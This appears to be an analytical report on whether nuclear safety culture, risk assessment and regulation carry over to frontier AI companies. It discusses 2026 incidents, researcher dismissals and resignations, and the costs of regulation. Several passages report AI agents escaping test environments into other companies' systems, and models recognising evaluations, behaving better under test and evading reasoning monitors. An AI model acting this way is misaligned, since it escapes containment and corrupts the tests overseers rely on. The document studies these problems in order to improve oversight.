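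The case for a safety culture is strong where detailed rules are missing or out of date, as they often are in AI. OpenAI's staff had no rule for what to do when an agent in a test reached the internet, so the outcome depended on what they considered normal.

Manheim's first obstacle is the most serious, because INSAG's definition depends on people knowing how significant an issue is. Nuclear workers agree that they must not let a core melt. At an AI company, one engineer may see an agent's escape from a test as a software fault while another sees it as a step towards catastrophe, and each will think the other gives it the wrong amount of attention. A company can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which events will stop work, however people interpret them.

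Another risk is that AI companies will offer safety culture in place of regulation. American nuclear plants developed their safety culture under a regulator that could shut them down and an industry body that could embarrass their chief executives, whereas AI developers face weaker versions of both.

### A questioning attitude

The events of 2026 provide some evidence on individual traits of safety culture. OpenAI's response to its summer warnings looks much like Davis-Besse's response to the acid. In both cases, staff dealt with the immediate problem but did not work out what it meant.

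Anthropic also missed an intrusion for months, but it later showed more of a questioning attitude. It kept testing its first explanation of its incidents and then withdrew it, although the new explanation was less flattering to its models.

### The shelved release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

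This is the best public evidence of conservative decision-making at a frontier developer, because the company gave up something valuable, whereas FirstEnergy argued for more time in a comparable position. The decision also suggests that the tests had consequences, since staff had a standard that a model could fail.

It is still only one decision, and OpenAI made it under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face intrusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a strong safety culture would shelve such a model nine times in ten, and a company with a weak culture but a worried public would do so six times in ten. An observer who started at even odds should be 60 per cent confident that the culture is strong after seeing one model shelved. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A list of every model that came close to the limit over several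 years, with the managers' decision on each, would be more informative.

### The three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers published a letter to the company's safety committees a week later, and OpenAI replied the next day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both the researchers' and the company's accounts.

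OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

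Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the policy, the messages and how the company treated other people who shared similar information. Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces consistently, and that rule may still stop staff from telling an evaluator what it needs to know.

The effect on the remaining staff matters more for safety culture. In their letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Nuclear regulators treat such fear as a problem even when a dismissal was lawful. In 2016, for instance, the NRC wrote to the operator of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee because it had found that control-room staff did not feel free to raise concerns. The evidence about OpenAI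 is much weaker because it comes from former employees in dispute with the company. OpenAI could test the claim with an anonymous staff survey run by outsiders.

### The two resignations

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

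Hubinger therefore accepted much of what Coxon said about the danger. He was a senior employee and kept his job after publishing such a figure, which is modest evidence that staff at Anthropic are free to raise concerns. However, a general forecast is easier for an employer to tolerate than criticism of a particular release.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson has since called for AI releases to have the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear power plants, according to Chen's *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* (2026).

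Robinson's criticism is more directly relevant to safety culture than Coxon's. Coxon objected mainly to what the companies are building, an objection that could apply even to a company whose staff follow every safety practice. Robinson had seen how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, so he was well placed to judge how it made decisions. Outsiders would still need examples to check his verdict of "broken". The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported within days of his departure becoming public, is evidence against that verdict.

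### The limits of public episodes

News about an AI company's culture comes from people who speak publicly and from the company responding to them, and both have strong reasons to do so. Most of these companies' thousands of employees say nothing in public, which could be because they are satisfied, afraid or bound by contract.

Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty with complaints, but they have far more data. In 2010 the NRC received about six complaints from workers at the average American site and 66 from workers at the site with the most. Regulators can therefore spot a sudden rise at one plant by comparing it with that plant's past and with other plants. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI companies, so two resignations in one autumn could be unusually many or about normal.

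In October 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. If the most worried people take this advice, a later survey of the remaining staff could show more confidence in safety even though nothing has improved.

### Asking the staff

No frontier developer seems to have published a safety culture survey like the one at American nuclear plants, though the method would transfer fairly easily. Questions about what colleagues and managers do would be more useful than questions about personal commitment. For example, employees might respond to the statement "People on my team stop a test when they do not understand an alarm". An outside body should collect the answers so that managers could not identify anyone.

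Researchers could not repeat the Morrow study across the AI industry, because there are too few companies. A correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant with 63 plants, but with six developers it would have to exceed 0.81. Researchers could instead compare teams within one company. In a 2000 study cited by Morrow and colleagues, Dov Zohar found that the safety climate of work groups at a single manufacturer predicted minor injuries over the next five months. An AI developer could compare its teams' safety climate scores with the number of alarms they left unexplained or safeguards they failed to restore after a test.

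### Legal protection for speaking up

American nuclear workers have had federal protection against retaliation since 1978. A worker who loses a job after raising a safety concern can complain to the Department of Labor. If the concern contributed to the dismissal, the employer has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. A similar procedure would suit the dispute at OpenAI, because an outside authority would see the evidence the public can't.

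AI workers have newer and narrower protection. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer from another team who notices a problem may not be protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

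Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, but it applies only to breaches of the law, and much of what worries safety researchers does not break the law.

Company whistleblowing policies could fill some of the gaps if staff knew about them and trusted them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in its *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full policy.

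The new laws are also poorly suited to the growing role of private evaluators. California's act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them. It does not list evaluators such as METR, even when the company has invited them to investigate.

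## How far reactors and AI systems are alike

In the autumn of 2026 two people urged AI companies to copy the nuclear industry. One was David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches. He made his case in an essay in The Atlantic, which AFP summarised in *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, published in Japan Today. He thought the summer's incidents were typical of a workplace where people act quickly and flexibly. He wanted redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that an inevitable human error "does not open a door to disaster".

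In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another. Bhardwaj argues that they should regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry did, before they lose their credibility and face legal consequences after an accident, but still considers government regulation essential.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists Cha's 2024 article on the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations among works that see uses for functions like the IAEA's, such as setting standards and promoting safe use. According to Hatz, Cha also saw obstacles, because software is more diffuse and changes faster than nuclear material, and private companies dominate its development. RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, hoped that an agency like the IAEA could bring American and European AI rules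 closer together.

The nuclear industry became safer while it used these methods, which makes the case for borrowing them attractive. But the methods grew up around a particular machine and a particular industry, so the argument depends on five premises:

1. Experts can list the ways an accident could happen and estimate how likely each one is.
2. The thing they examine does not react to the examination.
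3. The hazard stays at a known site under one licensed operator.
4. Companies suffer from each other's accidents, and a regulator stands behind their voluntary reviews.
5. The added safety is worth its cost.

### A fault tree for lost power

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident they have never seen by combining the probabilities of failures they have seen many times. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens if each protection works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one protection and works back to its possible causes.

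Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in ten years and has two emergency generators. Each generator fails to start 1.5 per cent of the time, and starts but soon stops another 0.5 per cent. Engineers add probabilities when any one of several causes would produce a failure (a very close approximation when the numbers are small), and multiply them when a failure requires several things to go wrong together.

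| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One generator fails | 0.015 + 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Both fail independently | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| One cause, such as bad fuel, stops both | Estimate | 0.0006 |
| The plant has no emergency power | 0.0004 + 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| Staff fail to restore power in time | Estimate | 0.1 |
| The core melts in this way, per year | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |

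The result is one meltdown in 100,000 years. An analyst who left out the bad fuel would get one in 250,000 years. The tree also helps the operator decide where to spend money. Halving each generator's own failure rate would reduce the risk by 30 per cent, but separate fuel supplies could reduce it by up to 60 per cent.

A real probabilistic risk assessment covers thousands of accident sequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes its three levels, which estimate the frequency of core damage, the chance of a radioactive release and the harm to people outside the plant. Regulators also require a pass-or-fail analysis that uses no probabilities. The operator assumes a specified severe accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, together with the worst single failure of a safety system, and must show that the core would still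 survive.

### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the first full assessment of this kind for the NRC. His 1975 study, which put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, caused a long dispute. A panel of the American Physical Society objected that the study had neglected long-term harm, such as cancers from caesium in the environment. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary.

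The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It began with a small loss of coolant, which the staff then made worse. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were more likely than large ones and had allowed for human error, so the accident restored much of the method's reputation. By the 1990s every American plant had its own assessment.

The estimate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years is still hard to check. It implies a 23 per cent chance of at least one meltdown in the roughly 5,200 reactor-years of American operation so far. One has happened, which neither confirms nor refutes the estimate. Worldwide, there have been three severe accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, while the estimate implies one. If it were correct, the chance of three or more would be 8 per cent, so it was probably too low for the world's reactors, many of which differ from the American designs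 in the study.

Rasmussen's team also treated tsunamis as a negligible risk because it assumed that coastal plants would withstand the largest expected waves. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi had not met that condition.

### Why AI has no equivalent

Engineers can estimate how likely a power system is to fail because they know its parts and how often each part fails. Nobody can do this for a large AI model. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than assembling it from parts they designed, and cannot fully explain how those numbers produce its behaviour. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* compares the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

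Engineers who know a system's parts can support claims about it that nobody could test directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from American aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. An AI developer lacks known parts and has to rely mostly on trials of the whole model. To be 95 per cent confident that a model does serious harm in fewer than one run in a million, the developer would need about three million harmless runs that resembled real use, and would have to start again with the next model.

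AI agents can also search for ways to fail. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in its test environment during a run, the chance that at least one agent finds it over 10,000 runs is 63 per cent. OpenAI's agents exchanged ideas on a message board before the Hugging Face intrusion, so unlike reactor pumps, they could learn from each other's discoveries.

Murray and colleagues accept that quantitative modelling of AI risk is "still in its infancy". To estimate the yearly damage from cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 groups that each make four attempts a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $2 million of damage per success would cause $40 million of damage a year. If AI doubled both the attempts and the success rate, the total would be $160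 million.

There is little data on harm caused by AI, so experts have to estimate most of these figures. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of nine, and by 81 if all the errors were in the same direction. Murray and colleagues therefore give ranges instead of single numbers. They do not claim that the method works for harms that build up slowly across society, such as lost jobs.

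Supporters of the comparison can point out that Rasmussen's figures were also rough, but his study was still useful because it drew attention to small leaks. This is a good argument for drawing the trees. A tree for the Hugging Face intrusion would show that it required a gap in the test environment, an alarm that did not lead staff to stop the test, and a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. The company could work on each without knowing the overall probability.

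It could also use the pass-or-fail approach by requiring that no single error can connect a test to the internet. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including aviation and finance, combine probabilities with fixed requirements. They doubt that anyone can give firm guarantees about models as opaque as today's. So for now, experts can analyse accident paths in the equipment and procedures around a model much better than those inside it.

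### Models that recognise tests

People at a nuclear plant may behave better during a review, but pumps and other machinery work the same whether or not an inspector is watching.

Unlike reactors, AI models may recognise when they are being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. By September 2026 OpenAI was using the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning in which a model considers how it will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was under evaluation. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

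If an AI model behaves better when it recognises a test, a company's results could be misleading even if its staff are honest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.5 per cent of them. If its successor has the same fault but recognises nine tests in ten, they will see 0.1 per cent. The successor will look five times safer, although it is just as dangerous.

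A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes it is in an exercise may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere. Recognising a test may also make little difference, as Anthropic found when more realistic surroundings barely changed what Mythos 5 did. Evaluators therefore need to measure how a model's beliefs affect its actions, as well as how often it mentions being in a test.

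Machines have detected tests before. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI developers can do something similar by searching records of real use, which is how Anthropic found the January break-in.

Relying on this has two problems. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that detected tests, so the company could remove it, but a language model's ability to detect tests comes from its training, and nobody knows how to delete it cleanly. Records of real use also come too late to help decide whether to release a model. A nuclear operator has to prove its case before start-up, and an AI developer has to decide on release using test results, which are less reliable.

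### Copies of a model

The world has about 440 power reactors, and every regulator knows where the ones it oversees are. A trained model, by contrast, is a set of files that can be copied. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that very little can prevent a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply with some further training. The European Commission can order a recall, but that would not remove copies on private computers.

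Much of the industry wants more downloadable models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations called for wider adoption of such models in a letter of 24 July 2026, described by Scott (2026) in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. More than 270 had signed by 3 August. Four days after the letter appeared, employees of frontier developers published another, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures.

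The comparison with a reactor works better for the most capable models, however, because they mostly run on their developers' own servers. One company controls the model, can monitor its use and can withdraw it. Anthropic disabled two models in June after the government's order. Switching off a model is in one respect easier than shutting down a reactor, because there is no decay heat to remove afterwards.

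Unlike a reactor's containment, supervision of the leading AI developers provides control only until somebody steals the weights or releases an equally capable model. If open models were nine months behind the best closed ones, for example, supervision would give society a valuable nine months to prepare for each new ability.

Nuclear safety does have experience with hazards away from large sites. Regulators license and track the many thousands of radiation sources that hospitals and factories use, though this system can fail, as the deaths in Goiânia showed. Unlike a radiation source, a model can be stolen by copying it, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies. A model also doesn't decay as radioactive material does.

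People exposed to a copied model may also be hard to identify. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* recommends working out who benefits from a radiation risk, who decides on it and who is exposed to it. The people most exposed to a reactor live nearby and can attend a public hearing, whereas a victim of fraud committed with a copied model may live anywhere and never have heard of its developer.

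AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) favors relying on the institutions that already govern medicines, bank loans and other areas where people use AI. This makes sense for a medical chatbot that gives bad advice, because a health regulator understands the harm and can act against the seller. It does not help when an agent escapes during an internal test, because there is no customer and the incident belongs to no obvious sector.

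### Whether AI companies share a fate

Bhardwaj's word "hostages" recalls Rees's explanation of INPO, but it covers two different situations. American utilities feared each other's accidents, and fear of a shared disaster encourages companies to restrain each other. Bhardwaj also describes a race in which one company's recklessness makes the others feel compelled to follow. In that race, fear of falling behind encourages companies to hurry.

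The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether an incident at one AI company affects the others. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Six companies then signed the same White House Accord, although not all of them had caused a major incident. But the June export order applied only to Anthropic, and when a European Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall in September, the question was about OpenAI.

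Customers can also move from one AI company to another within days, whereas a utility rarely gained customers when a distant reactor melted down. Suppose an accident at a competitor led to new rules that cost an AI company $5 billion, but brought it customers worth $8 billion. The company would be $3 billion better off and would have little selfish reason to help prevent the accident.

Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, suspects that talk of a common danger serves the companies' interests. If the government accepted that superintelligence threatened everyone, it might protect the companies from antitrust law when they agreed to stop competing. This is a good reason to look closely at any joint agreement, but it does not show that the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a real risk. The suspicion applies less to peer review than to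 an agreement on how fast to release models.

Federal law also makes American utilities share the cost of a large nuclear accident. Work by Trout, included in Hatz's review, examines nuclear liability rules, such as compulsory insurance, as a precedent for AI catastrophes. If six developers each had to pay up to $1 billion after an accident at any of them, each would have a direct financial reason to care about the others' safety. No such law exists for AI, but the nuclear law shows that governments can make companies share the consequences of an accident where the market does not.

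The premise also requires a regulator behind the voluntary reviews. The EU has one that can act after a model's release, but, as Steinbock objects, the White House Accord has no effective enforcement. The June order shows that the American government can stop a model when it wants to. But an improvised intervention supports peer review less than a published rule would, because a company cannot know whether a good report would protect it from intervention.

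### What nuclear regulation cost

The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued in 1990 that constantly changing regulation had quadrupled the cost of an American plant, after adjusting for inflation. Builders had to change designs during construction, so they tore out finished work and paid interest on loans while the plant earned nothing.

Later research attributes less of the rise in reactor construction costs to regulation. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues analysed five decades of American construction and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of this. The effects of regulation and indirect expenses overlap, since a rule that delays construction also increases the cost of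 supervision. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared countries and found that construction costs had risen much less in many of them than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea. Reactors everywhere need safety rules, so these differences probably depend a great deal on how each country writes its rules and organises construction.

If nuclear power is so expensive that people burn coal instead, more people die from air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths since 1971. A rule that stops a reactor from opening can therefore cause deaths, though nobody will trace them to the rule.

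A regulator might weigh a safety measure by estimating the losses it would prevent. Wheatley and colleagues' figures imply that Fukushima cost about $160 billion. If every meltdown cost this much and each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the expected loss would be $8 million per reactor per year. A measure that halved the risk would be worth $4 million per reactor per year, not counting any losses the $160 billion leaves out. Some regulators go further. Under a principle that Touzet and colleagues describe, they require a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

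For AI, people cannot agree on the numbers needed to calculate expected losses. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $160 billion accident at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, the expected yearly losses are $16 million and $1.6 billion. The first expert would reject many safeguards that the second would consider well worth the money. Someone who fears human extinction will also consider $160 billion too low.

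Disputes over nuclear construction mainly concern design and licensing rules, which cost far more than a public event scale or a visit by fourteen reviewers. The nuclear record is therefore much stronger evidence against changing requirements while companies are building to them than against reporting incidents or inviting reviewers.

### Promotion and regulation in one body

Worries about overregulation are as old as the nuclear industry. DailyAI quotes Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The commission had to both promote and regulate the technology. Critics argued that it neglected safety, and Congress split it up in 1974. Japan separated the two tasks only after the Fukushima accident.

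Separating safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear energy has a disadvantage too, because the public blames a safety regulator for accidents but gives it no credit for clean electricity. Its staff therefore have more reason to refuse applications than to approve them. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

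Pressure can also come from customers. In AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf criticise efforts to loosen nuclear regulation so that AI companies can get power sooner. Nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, much longer than AI companies want to wait. The European AI Office has a version of the old conflict, because it both enforces the AI Act and supports AI development in Europe. Japan's experience suggests that outsiders should watch what the office does when enforcement would hurt a European company, although its dual role does not make it weak.

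### Forty-three works on the nuclear analogy

Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that draw on nuclear history or governance to make recommendations for AI. She also followed up the references in those works. The 43 works she selected fall into four groups: the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

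Most of the literature on nuclear lessons for AI is about bombs, arms races and treaties. A relatively new group of writers, including Manheim, Ortega, and Merlin Stein and colleagues, focuses on domestic safety. They want developers to show in advance that their activities keep risks below set limits, and many want an oversight body with a clear mandate and technical expertise. Hatz describes this group as "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven methods.

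The selection of works may explain some of that optimism. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case. Writers who think the comparison is useless have little reason to study reactor regulation in detail, so they are probably missing from the group. Many of the included works also draw on aviation, medicines or finance, and their optimism may come as much from those fields as from nuclear power.

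Hatz mainly argues that a comparison can be useful even if the two things are not much alike. It can supply concepts, serve as a warning about what failed, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. Her examples come mostly from weapons policy, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

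The argument also applies to plant safety. The concept of a common cause failure, in which one cause disables several components, helps to explain how the same false argument could make both a model and its monitor fail, even though they are unlike pumps and other plant equipment. The 2007 review of Japan's regulator shows why a reviewer's praise should not be taken as proof that a regulator is independent.

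Comparing reactors with AI systems is useful if nuclear experience helps people avoid a mistake they would otherwise make, and does so better than experience from another industry. A looser standard that counts similarities as models and differences as warnings is less helpful, because every comparison would meet it.

### Objections about weapons

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the nuclear model much more firmly. They argue that inspectors can detect tiny traces of plutonium or enriched uranium, while AI is software that people can copy and use for almost anything. They also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI.

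Many of the objections in this debate concern the control of weapons. The table shows how much each one matters for plant safety.

| Objection | Source | Importance for plant safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs no controllable material like enriched uranium | Afina and Lewis; AI Frontiers | None, because safety reviewers do not look for diverted material |
| No clear line separates civil from military AI | Klyman and Piliero | Little, because a badly run system is dangerous whatever its purpose |
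| A first nuclear weapon changes a country's power at once, but AI does so by degrees | AI Frontiers | None |
| Nobody can contain software once it has spread | Afina and Lewis; Klyman and Piliero | Great for downloadable models, less for models on a developer's servers |
| The risk of catastrophe is hypothetical | Afina and Lewis | Great, because it affects how much safety is worth paying for |
| Acting too fast to control AI could do harm | Afina and Lewis | Great, for the same reason |

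Since 2023, AI agents have left their test environments and entered other companies' systems, so loss of control is no longer only theoretical. None of these incidents caused a catastrophe, and experts still disagree about whether a similar incident could.

Afina and Lewis reject nuclear safeguards as a model for AI and would prefer a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, thorough audits and assessments of direct and indirect effects. This is closer to nuclear safety regulation than their title suggests, since a nuclear operator also has to satisfy a regulator before start-up and again later.

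Medicine may be a better comparison than reactors for judging AI models. Regulators approve some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work, because trials show what they do in patients. AI developers can similarly test their models but cannot fully explain how they work. Drug trials have an advantage over AI tests, however, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.
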